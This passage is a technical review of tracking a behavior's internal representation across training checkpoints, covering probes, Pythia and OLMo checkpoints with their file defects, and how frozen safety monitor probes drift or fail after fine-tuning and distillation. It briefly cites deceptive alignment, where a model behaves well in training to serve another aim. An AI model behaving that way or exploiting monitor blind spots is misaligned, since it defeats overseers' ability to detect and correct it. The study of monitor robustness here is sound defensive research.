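# Tracking a Behavior's Internal Representation Across Training Checkpoints

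## What can change inside a network while its behavior stays the same

A language model is trained through many small weight updates, and developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A researcher can take the same measurement at step 1,000, step 64,000 and the end of training to trace how one of the finished model's behaviors took shape inside it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) treats this as a field of its own, the study of how a mechanism formed and which other mechanisms it replaced.

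A network can keep giving the same outputs while the way it computes them changes. An internal measurement can also change a great deal even when the computation stays the same.

Suppose a model tends to agree with its user. When asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it answers no, but if the user adds "I'm fairly sure it is", it answers yes. Where in the network is this tendency represented, and is the representation the same at two different checkpoints?

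### The parts of the network and the tools for reading it

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps one vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, write the update at layer l as

x′ = xₗ₋₁ + Attention(xₗ₋₁)
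xₗ = x′ + MLP(x′)

where attention brings in information from other positions and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position on its own. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the prediction of the next token.

Since layers pass on their results by adding vectors, information can lie along a direction in this space. Suppose the activation h at the answer position lies further along some direction w whenever the user has endorsed the claim. A linear probe learns w from labeled examples and computes σ(w·h + b), where b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability. To steer the model, a researcher adds λw to h while the model runs, with λ setting the strength, and checks whether the model agrees more often.

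Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognizable pattern, such as "the user has just stated a belief". A crosscoder does this for several checkpoints together. A circuit is the set of attention heads, neurons and connections that produces the behavior. For example, it might include one head that carries the user's belief to the answer position and the neurons that then raise the score of "yes". To find a circuit, researchers often use activation patching, in which they copy activations from one run of the network into another and look for the places where the copy changes the answer.

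Kendiukhov stresses that a successful probe shows only a correlation. The network may hold the information without using it, or a powerful enough probe may have learned the task by itself. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes of the Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. Probes scored at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onward, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet pushing activations along the probe's direction had a larger effect than random pushes in only 5 of 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, and in four of those five it made the answer worse. The tasks were artificial contrasts of answer format and each push touched a single layer, so the result shows that a probe can succeed even when pushing along its direction has no more effect than a random push, but not how common this is.

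### Five things that can happen between two checkpoints

Now compare an early and a late checkpoint that agree with the user equally often on the same test prompts.

The simplest possibility is that nothing relevant has changed. The optimizer will have altered the weights somewhat, but the same heads write the same direction and the same later layers read it. Only in this case would someone who sees a constant rate of agreement in the outputs be right to conclude that the mechanism behind it is also unchanged.

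A network's internal coordinates can change without affecting its outputs. Let R be a rotation of the activation space. If every layer that used to write h now writes Rh, and every layer that used to read along w now reads along Rw, then each reading stays the same, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. (The network's normalization steps restrict which rotations work exactly.) The outputs therefore match on every input. The old probe, however, still measures along w. If the rotation has turned the agreement direction by an angle θ, the signal along w shrinks to cos θ of its former size, which is half at 60 degrees and zero at 90. Other signals may also have rotated into the w direction. A researcher who relied on that probe would report that the representation of agreement had faded, even though the network behaves exactly as before. Training is unlikely to produce such a clean rotation, but the example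 shows that a changed direction is not by itself evidence of a changed computation.

Some measures avoid this mistake but have other limitations. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared the activations at successive Pythia checkpoints with those at the end of training, using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotations. By 20% of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored about 0.8 for its MLP activations and 0.7 for attention, while the 70- and 160-million-parameter models scored about 0.5. So larger models settle earlier. But the score cannot distinguish unchanged activations from rotated ones. It also summarizes a layer's whole activation pattern, so a behavior's representation that occupies one direction among 2,560 could change completely and barely affect the score.

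The network may also keep its algorithm but change which parts carry it out. For example, a head in layer 10 might carry the user's belief to the answer position at the early checkpoint, while a head in layer 12 does so at the late checkpoint and the layer-10 head serves a different function. The network still finds the belief, carries it to the answer position, and raises the score of the agreeing answer. Its outputs stay the same on ordinary prompts and should stay nearly the same on unusual ones, but the earlier list of parts is out of date. A researcher who disables the layer-10 head at the late checkpoint will see no effect on the behavior and could wrongly conclude that the mechanism is gone.

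In a rebuild, one computation replaces another that gives the same answers on the usual inputs. For example, the early network might copy whatever opinion the user has stated, while the late network works out what sort of person the user is and gives the answer such a person would like. On a test set where every user states an opinion typical of their background, both networks give the same answers. But if a user mentions running a dairy farm for thirty years and asks whether milk is good for bones, the early network has no stated opinion to copy and answers as it would answer anyone, while the late network favors milk in its answer. A developer who measured agreement with users on the test set at the early checkpoint, judged it tolerable and found the same score later would have no warning of this.

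That is why a rebuild matters more than the other silent changes. A test result supports predictions about new inputs only while the model still uses the computation that produced it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider behavioral safety measures weak against failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training to serve some other aim. There too, more than one computation could produce good outputs on the training inputs.

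In the last case, the outputs do change. Developers train the model to stop flattering people, and it then agrees with users no more often than if they had given no opinion, but a probe can still recover the user's opinion from the activations. The outputs alone can't show whether training removed the mechanism behind the flattery or only disconnected it. The remaining representation is sometimes harmless, since a good assistant should be able to register what its user believes, but it could also mean that a little further training would bring the behavior back.

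Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a similar result in a different task. Their prompts pair names with words, add distracting text and then ask for the word that belongs to one name. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no trend. This is at best a partial example, because the behavior weakened but did not vanish. Ravulapalli and Chadha also caution that the lack of a trend does not prove that the information stayed constant. In another of their comparisons during code training, the refitted probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792.

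### Three senses of "the same representation"

Researchers may disagree over whether a representation survived training because they mean different things by "the same representation." They may mean that its direction is the same, so the vector w that picked out the user's opinion early in training still does. They may mean that the same components, such as heads and neurons, write and read the information. Or they may mean that the network performs the same computation, deriving the same intermediate quantities from its input and using them in the same way, even if the components and directions have changed.

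| Between the two checkpoints | Same direction | Same components | Same computation | Usual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | yes | yes | yes | same |
| Coordinate change | no | yes | yes | same |
| Turnover of components | possibly | no | yes | same |
| Rebuild | possibly | possibly in part | no | same |
| Behavior lost, representation kept | possibly | possibly in part | no | different |

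The "possibly" entries cause most of the difficulty. The copying network and the person-guessing network could both end by writing to the same "agree" direction, because the layers that turn this direction into a "yes" were already in place and nothing in training pushed them to change. The old probe would then keep working even though the computation that writes to that direction had been rebuilt. So neither a stable direction nor a lost one establishes whether the computation survived.

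Whether two checkpoints perform the same computation also depends on how finely the computation is described. No two checkpoints match weight for weight, but comparing only their answers on a fixed test set would miss a rebuilt mechanism that gives the same answers. The useful level lies in between, where a description such as "copies the stated opinion" makes predictions about untested inputs. A claim that a mechanism persisted or was replaced means little unless the researcher specifies which description it refers to.

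### The public checkpoint series

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained for this kind of study. The main suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and one trained on a copy with duplicate documents removed (the "deduped" version). Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. The model card, Hugging Face's *pythia 70m*, lists 154 checkpoints per model, at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so the checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, and a full run covers about 300 billion tokens.

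This spacing is too wide for some events. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, the Hugging Face user teys7007 retrained the 160-million-parameter model and saved it every 50 steps. The purpose was to resolve a short period in which the model does worse than chance at working out which of two named people a sentence refers to. Its performance was lowest at step 2,850, between two of the released checkpoints.

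A single run also cannot show whether a change is typical. Van der Wal et al. (2025) therefore released the PolyPythias, 45 more training runs that add about 7,000 checkpoints. The runs use nine new random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

Pythia stops at the end of pretraining. For a behavior like agreeing with the user, which chat training does much to shape, that is a serious limit, and here the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI are more useful. OLMo 2 has public pretraining checkpoints, which Ravulapalli and Chadha used at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and for the 7-billion model they also compared four stages:

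- the base model;
- the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT);
- the model after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO);
- the final Instruct model, after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

On their name-and-word task, failures fell from 194 in 400 at the base model to 58 after SFT, then to 49 and 48 at the next two snapshots. Nearly all of the drop happened between the base model and SFT, and the four snapshots don't show how it unfolded. From OLMo 3 they used Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, which has separate branches for individual steps of reinforcement learning. The falling accuracy described above came from this run. Apertus, from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, also includes both intermediate pretraining checkpoints and instruction-tuned versions, at 8 and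 70 billion parameters.

### Defects in the released checkpoints

All of this assumes that the file labeled step 16,000 holds the weights from step 16,000. For part of Pythia it did not.

The worst case is the 2.8-billion-parameter model. W. Li's audit, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, examined five generations of uploads and found that the standard version was corrupt in the latest three. In one generation, every standard and deduped checkpoint was a copy of the final checkpoint of an earlier upload. In the next, all the standard checkpoints were the same and nearly identical to the final deduped model. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights exceeded 0.99, compared with about 0.45 between the standard and deduped models in an intact generation. In the current repository, two file formats repeat a single set of weights at every step, while the third contains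 the deduped model's weights for each step. Two researchers who request the same checkpoint could therefore study different networks if they load different file formats.

Others found the same fault. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that, in a check of 23 Pythia revisions, the 2.8B files for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 loaded identical parameters, and it excludes those files. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out the 2.8B size. Xun caught the duplicates before collecting any results on them and switched to a revision that passed the check.

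This fault is dangerous for checkpoint studies because it resembles a finding. If the weights are the same at every step, an early probe never loses accuracy, steering works equally well throughout, and every feature has a match. A researcher could mistakenly conclude that the representation formed early and did not change.

Li's main question was whether the deduped 2.8B model was really trained on the deduplicated Pile. He resumed its training from step 0 on each version of the Pile and compared the results with the published weights. The standard Pile consistently gave a slightly closer match (a cosine similarity of 0.999994 against 0.999992 in the best run). For the 70-million-parameter deduped model, which he used as a control, the deduped data gave the closer match. He calls this convincing but not conclusive evidence that the 2.8B "deduped" model was trained on the standard Pile. Its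 checkpoints are still a genuine training sequence, but comparing the two data versions at that size would be unsafe.

EleutherAI trained Pythia-1B in bf16, a 16-bit number format with a wider range than fp16, which it used for every other size. According to the project's README, as mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, it made this exception because the 1B model hit a loss spike late in fp16 training and could not recover. The 1B checkpoints are usable, but a comparison across sizes that includes them mixes a change of size with a change of number format.

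The Pythia releases also have smaller faults. Hugging Face's thread *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing* lists missing revisions of the 12B model, which a maintainer later uploaded. Pythia Paths, an unsigned note that links to specific file versions, reports that until February 2026 the repositories for the 14- and 31-million-parameter models held models trained on deduplicated data. If so, the published PolyPythias comparisons between the original run and the new seeds at those sizes vary both the seed and the data. The note also reports that the 6.9B and 12B models used a different initialization scheme from the smaller ones, and that in the first release of the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models the label "step 1,000" meant optimizer step 500.

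The usual safeguard is a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do. Xun required every checkpoint in a series to have its own hash before it entered the study, and recommends this to anyone working with public checkpoints, because checking a file's size or loading it successfully won't reveal a duplicate. The third file format of the 2.8B model would still pass this check, because its steps all differ from one another, and only a comparison with the deduped series reveals that they are copies. Hashes can also differ when the weights are the same. For the 70M deduped model, Pythia Paths found that "main" and "step143000" matched in one file format and differed in another. Comparing the parameters directly, as Li did between models, shows whether two files hold the same weights even when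 their bytes differ. Because EleutherAI was repairing the corrupt files when Li wrote, researchers also need to record exactly which version they downloaded.

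## Probes refitted at each checkpoint and probes carried forward unchanged

A researcher can track a behavior across a verified series of checkpoints by training a new linear probe at each checkpoint or by training one probe and reusing it. Suppose 1,000 prompts are labeled by whether the user has endorsed a false claim. The researcher trains a refitted probe on those labels at each checkpoint t, which gives a new direction wₜ. Its score shows whether any direction in the probed layer separates the two groups. The researcher trains a frozen probe only once, then applies its direction w₀ and constant b unchanged to later checkpoints. Its score shows whether the old direction still separates the groups.

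The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone. If the refitted probe stays at 0.95 while the frozen one falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the information is still in the layer but w₀ no longer detects it. If both fall to 0.70 and the refitted probe had enough training examples, no linear probe in that layer can recover the missing information.

Most of the studies below score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves AUROC unchanged.

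### What refitted probes have found

Early work used refitted probes to find out when a model learns different things. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a model that learns by predicting masked words, and probed about 62 checkpoints over a million updates. To test grammar, they trained a new linear classifier at each checkpoint to label words with their part of speech and similar properties. About grammar, 97% of the total improvement came within the first 20% of RoBERTa's training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of its training to reach 97% of its best score, and on many reasoning tests it never improved much.

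In that comparison, the grammar classifier worked on activations, while the tests of facts scored the word the model predicted for a blank. The slower rise on facts could therefore reflect a delay in using information rather than in storing it. But Liu and colleagues also ran grammar tests on the model's own predictions, and most of those scores rose at least as fast as the classifier's, so the type of measurement is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

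This kind of accuracy curve shows when information became decodable, but not whether it stayed in the same place. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the probes themselves in *Subspace Chronicles*. They used the MultiBERTs, public versions of BERT (RoBERTa's predecessor) trained for two million steps from five random starting points. Many tasks were already close to their final scores at step 20,000, the first released checkpoint after initialization, so the team trained 29 earlier checkpoints. They fitted 2,610 probes across nine language tasks. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training.

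Each probe defines a small subspace of the activations, and the angle between two subspaces ranges from 0 degrees (the same) to 90 degrees (unrelated). Müller-Eberstein and colleagues saw a range of angles for a single task within one training run, which included angles of around 60 degrees. Between runs with different random seeds, the angles exceeded 80 degrees although the scores differed little, so probes with similar scores can use very different subspaces. Part of each angle may come from the fitting, since two probes trained on different samples from one checkpoint also differ somewhat. A frozen probe avoids this problem because it uses the same subspace at every checkpoint.

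Neither team examined how the network computes what the probe reads. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) does this in a network small enough to work out the computation from the weights. Earlier work had found that a single subspace in a language model often separates true statements from false ones across many topics, but it isn't obvious why learning to predict the next word would produce such a subspace.

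They attribute this to falsehoods appearing in clusters. In a corpus of news articles with labeled events, about 2.1% of the event mentions were certainly false, but two mentions from the same article were both false twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict whether the next claim is false.

Their artificial training data consists of sequences of four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that knows which kind of sequence it is in can predict the second attribute better. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving is

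H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits,

which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

Let g(x) be the correct attribute for subject x. Write e for the vector that represents a token on input and u for the direction that raises a token's probability on output. In the one-layer network, the trained value matrix W acts roughly as follows:

W eₓ = −α₁ eₓ + β₁ u₍g(x)₎
W e_y = α₂ e₍g⁻¹(y)₎ − β₂ u_y

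with all four coefficients positive. For the subject, the network subtracts the subject's own vector and adds the attribute it expects. For the attribute, it does the reverse, adding the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracting the attribute. Attention sums the two. When y = g(x), the terms partly cancel, and the squared length of the sum is smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ than for a false pair. The network's normalization step then divides by the length. True pairs therefore come out with larger values in the remaining coordinates, and a flat boundary can separate them from false pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalization step no such boundary exists at the attribute's position.

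They also refitted probes during the training of a version in which every parameter could change. Although 99% of the training sequences were true, they trained and tested the probes on equal numbers of true and false ones, so a probe could not succeed by always answering "true". The networks memorized the facts within a few steps, but true and false sequences became linearly separable only much later. The simpler model's weights explain the delay, because the part of W that maps a subject to its attribute forms before the parts that produce the cancellation. The rise in a refitted probe's score therefore does mark the arrival of a new computation here, built on the fact lookup, though the score alone could not have established this. "True" in this model also means only "the attribute that usually follows this subject".

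### Controls for a refitted probe

A high probe score doesn't show that training put the information there. An untrained transformer already passes the identity of each word into the residual stream, so a probe can learn from its own training examples that "Paris" is a noun. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore compared every checkpoint with the network at step 0. Liu and colleagues trained the same probe on a random vector for each word, and on GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. They cite a 2019 finding by Hewitt and Liang that probes can memorize labels regardless of what the activations contain. A direct check is to assign each word a random label and retrain the probe, because any accuracy above chance then comes from memorization.

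A probe can also score well by relying on the wording of the prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words, as in killing a Python process and killing a person. A classifier given only the prompt's characters reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On OR-Bench, which draws its prompts from other sources, the text classifier reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, so in one of the four models the activations added almost nothing. Because the prompts' words are the same at every checkpoint, a probe that depends on them will give a flat curve however much the network changes.

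If a researcher tries thirty layers and reports the one that scores best on the test prompts, part of that score is luck, and the best layer can jump between checkpoints. To avoid this, Tsatsos split the prompts into eight groups, chose the layer using seven of them and tested on the eighth. He also repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model and got similar results. In the two studies of RoBERTa and BERT, the probe instead learned its own weighting of all the layers at each checkpoint. This is a reasonable way to check whether the information exists in any layer, but it would hide the information moving from layer 4 to layer 9.

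Finally, a probe near its maximum score can't register much change. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3, and 0.999 to about 4.4. The classes can thus move apart by a third while the score rises by less than 0.01. Xun's Pythia probes, already near the maximum early in training, could have missed a large change in the representation.

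Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a measure with more room at the top, called codelength. It counts the bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the activations:

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y|x)] + KL(β‖γ)

The first term is the information needed to correct the probe's predictions. The second is the information needed to describe the probe itself, measured as the divergence of the distribution over its weights, β, from a simple default distribution, γ. If the classes become easier to separate, L falls even when the probe was already classifying every example correctly.

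### Frozen probes after fine-tuning

Frozen probes have become a practical concern because developers use probes as monitors, for instance to flag harmful requests, and then update the monitored model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four tasks on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied them unchanged to updated versions of each model. The study tested 2,520 combinations, using six layers, five probe seeds and up to twelve updates per model.

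Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 combinations. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, lowered it by at least that much in 43% of combinations. QLoRA, which does the same on top of a quantized model, did so in 54%. In about one in seven of the fine-tuned combinations, the probe's AUROC ended below 0.70.

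The task mattered almost as much as the update. Large drops occurred in 57% of combinations for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for prompts the model should refuse. Safety fine-tuning directly retrains refusal but left the refusal probe comparatively stable, so changing a behavior doesn't necessarily disturb the direction its probe uses.

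Duan also trained a new probe on the updated model in each of 42 combinations, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. So in most of these cases the information was still present but had moved, though it may have been lost in others. Fitting a map between the old and new activations also made the frozen probes work again, as the next section describes.

### A worked example: shift, rotation and erasure

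A representation can move in several ways, and they affect a frozen probe differently. In an example with two-dimensional activations, harmless prompts at the early checkpoint center on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe scores a prompt by its first coordinate and flags anything above 1.5. With equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, it classifies 93% correctly, and its AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98.

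If training then adds 3 to the first coordinate of every activation, harmless prompts center on 3 and harmful ones on 6. The probe now flags nearly all prompts of both kinds, and its accuracy falls to 53%. Harmful prompts still outscore harmless ones as often as before, so AUROC stays at 0.98. Raising the threshold by 3, to 4.5, would restore the probe's original accuracy.

Suppose instead that the activations rotate by 60 degrees around the origin. The harmful prompts now center on (1.5, 2.6), but the unchanged probe still measures only the first coordinate. Its AUROC falls to Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86, and changing the threshold can't restore it. A probe refitted to the rotated activations still scores 0.98. If training erases the distinction altogether, both groups center on the same point and no probe beats chance.

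| Change between checkpoints | Frozen probe, accuracy at old threshold | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refitted probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shift by 3 along the probe's direction | 53% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 72% | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Erasure | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A shift of any size along the second coordinate would change none of these numbers, because the probe ignores that coordinate. Small rotations also have little effect. After a 30-degree rotation, the probe keeps cos 30° ≈ 87% of the separation, and AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.97.

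### Thresholds that fail while the ranking survives

Released models show the shift pattern clearly. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes for harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds unchanged across 16 public model updates. False alarms rose most between Mistral-7B v0.1 and its Instruct version, from 1.01% to 15.12% of benign prompts, while AUROC slipped only from 0.917 to 0.911. The opposite failure occurred between Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and v0.2, where the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37% and AUROC again barely changed. By Duan's criteria, which use AUROC alone, none of the 18 tests counted as a failure.

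To see how much a simple shift explains, Shire and Kim took the benign scores s from the old model and gave them the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of the scores from the new one:

s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

In 90.5% of 63 tests, the ratio of these adjusted scores' false-alarm rate to the old rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change. Adjusting only the mean achieved this in 73% of tests. So adjusting the mean is usually enough to get this close, but a change in spread matters too.

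Their fine-tuning experiments help explain why some updates disturb a probe and others don't. They trained Mistral-7B v0.1 for 25 steps on general instructions (the Alpaca dataset) and, separately, on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF). The average benign activation moved 29 units with the general data and 51 with the safety data, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single coordinate. Nearly all of this movement was perpendicular to the probe's direction, with cosines of about −0.001 for the general data and 0.041 for the safety data. But over 51 units, a cosine of 0.041 gives a shift of about 2 units along the probe, compared with almost nothing for the general data, and the safety-trained model had far more false alarms. These are single training runs, so the exact figures could differ with another seed.

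A small component of a large movement is hard to detect with measures that cover the whole layer. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, centered kernel alignment, the similarity score described earlier, was at least 0.993 at every layer, but false alarms at the probe's layer roughly tripled.

Shire and Kim also followed OLMo 2 7B through its training stages. False alarms rose almost sixfold from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, then by only 5% and 6% over the next two stages. The prompt format also changed from plain text to a chat template at supervised fine-tuning, and they could not separate its effect from that of the new weights. When they read only the last token instead of averaging over the user's message, and chose the layer again to match, the sixfold rise disappeared. They describe an anonymous submission that found a similar pattern on OLMo 3 7B and Apertus-8B. Rankings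 were preserved while thresholds drifted, and the drift was smaller once a model had been through post-training. The general pattern therefore has some support, but the size of the shift depends heavily on which tokens the probe reads.

The change in a carried-forward probe's false-alarm rate also depends on the layer. When the base Mistral-7B went from v0.1 to v0.2, the rate was 1.01 times its old value at the layer chosen in advance and 2.89 times at the worst layer. A researcher who searched all the layers for drift would have found some even though the working monitor was unaffected.

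### Rotation between base and distilled models

Tsatsos directly measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated in four model families, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each base model had two successors, its developer's instruction-tuned version and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, which DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples curated with its stronger R1 model. The direction rotated 31 to 35 degrees under distillation and 17 to 34 degrees under instruction tuning. The AUROC of the frozen probes changed little, by −0.011 to +0.010 under distillation and −0.006 to +0.027 under instruction tuning.

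As in the worked example, a rotation of this size does little harm to a probe when the classes are well separated. The probes also kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than cosines of 0.82 to 0.86 would predict. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

Comparing the frozen probes' scores with their scores on the base model understates how much they lost. In the Llama family, the frozen probe scored 0.908 on the base model and 0.897 on the distilled one, a loss of 0.011. But a probe refitted on the distilled model scored 0.930, so the loss from rotation is closer to 0.033. Distillation had also moved harmful and harmless prompts further apart, which offset most of that loss. Whenever the separation between classes changes, a frozen probe should be compared with a probe refitted at the same checkpoint.

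Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to harmfulness, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by amounts comparable to the harmfulness direction. Much of the activation space had turned, so someone who measured only the harmfulness direction might have wrongly concluded that distillation had specifically changed how the model represents harm.

The results of the three studies of monitors are hard to reconcile. Distillation is a much heavier intervention than a small LoRA adapter, yet Duan found a median AUROC loss of 0.037 after LoRA, while Tsatsos found almost none after distillation. Shire and Kim found a median loss of 0.009 across nine LoRA runs, and they call the difference from Duan's result unexplained. Differences in study design may explain these results. Duan used a single token and a fixed set of six layers, including some where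 the probe performed poorly, and nearly half of the large drops came from the personal-information task. The other two studies averaged over several tokens, looked only for harmful requests, and used a layer where the probe performed well. Shire and Kim did see larger losses at other layers, up to 0.106. Frozen probes seem likely to last longest when they read a broad, well-separated property at a layer where they perform well, but nobody has yet shown which of these conditions matters most.

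### Probes carried through pretraining

Those updates all came after pretraining, but Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) carried probes forward through pretraining itself in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. Their probes predict from a model's internal states whether it will answer a question correctly, so developers can track ability without generating thousands of answers. Linear probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.58 over six benchmarks. Their "submodel probe", a small transformer that receives the model's activations layer by layer, reached 0.79.

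On OLMo 3 7B, a submodel probe trained at step 200,000 scored 0.764 there and 0.741 when applied unchanged at step 1,400,000, where a refitted probe scored 0.771. On Apertus-8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 at step 2,627,000, compared with 0.786 after refitting. A LoRA probe, which adds small trained matrices to the model's own weights, fell much further on OLMo 3, from 0.674 to 0.568 at the final checkpoint. Liu and colleagues suggest that the LoRA matrices suit one particular set of weights and become outdated as those weights change, whereas the activations that the submodel probe uses change more smoothly.

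They also call the relation between hidden states and success an invariant property of the architecture, but the results don't require that. Questions that are hard for a model at step 200,000 mostly remain hard later, so a probe that estimated difficulty from the question would also work on later checkpoints. Neither of their baselines, a linear probe and a prediction from the model's loss, excludes this explanation, and one of their tests points toward it. When they added random noise to the weights at step 800,000, the model's real success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the predicted rate fell only from 52% to 46%. The AUROC for ranking questions slipped from 0.79 to 0.76. As with the monitors, the probe still ranked questions well but made a large error in the overall level, because it largely missed the damage to the model.

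### Which changes each pattern allows

The table shows which of the five cases described at the start fit each result. Those cases are no change, coordinate change, turnover of components, rebuild, and lost behavior with a surviving representation. The matches hold assuming that the probes pass the controls and are applied to the same layer throughout.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Possible cases |
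|---|---|---|
| Ranking and threshold both hold | High | All five (a coordinate change only if it barely affects the old direction) |
| Ranking holds, threshold fails | High | All except "nothing changes" |
| Ranking falls | High | All except "nothing changes" |
| Ranking falls | Falls | Turnover of components or rebuild |

The last row, where both scores fall, rules out the most explanations. It rules out a pure coordinate change, because a refitted probe can adapt to a rotation or shift. It also rules out a representation that survives in linear form in that layer. If the behavior continues, the network may now compute the information in a later layer, or it may have switched to a computation that doesn't need it. If the behavior has also stopped, the representation may be gone, which is a sixth possibility missing from the original list.

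The two middle rows allow the same four cases. When a frozen probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, something has moved. Researchers usually describe this pattern as drift, although it doesn't show whether the representation changed coordinates or was rebuilt.

Even when both probes succeed, training may have rebuilt the computation upstream of the layer they read. For example, the copying and person-guessing networks both write to the "agree" direction. Refitting the probe won't reveal the change, and more prompts of the same kind won't help, because the two computations give the same result on those prompts.

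Different prompts might reveal the new computation. The dairy farmer's question about milk, which states no opinion, should move the late network's activations along the "agree" direction but not the early network's. At each checkpoint, the researcher can apply the frozen probe to this prompt and to the same question without the mention of the farm, then subtract one score from the other to cancel any shift common to both prompts. The researcher can then compare this difference across checkpoints. But this works only if the researcher has already guessed what the new computation might be.

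## Mapping one checkpoint's activations onto another's

When a frozen probe fails and a refitted one still works, the activations may only have changed coordinates. To test this, a researcher runs the same prompts through both checkpoints and fits a single map from each late activation to the early activation for the same prompt. Fitting the map requires no labels. If a rotation is enough, the activations have kept their relative arrangement, and the frozen probe will work again on the rotated late activations.

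### Finding the best rotation

Let Y hold the early activations, with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, and let X hold the late ones. The researcher first subtracts each column's mean, then looks for the orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, which preserves all lengths and angles) that minimizes the total squared error ‖XQ − Y‖². This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Since Q doesn't change lengths, ‖XQ‖ = ‖X‖, and the error expands to

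‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁, σ₂, … that are never negative. Substituting this and reordering the product inside the trace gives

tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, with Z = VᵀQᵀU.

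Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which means Q = UVᵀ.

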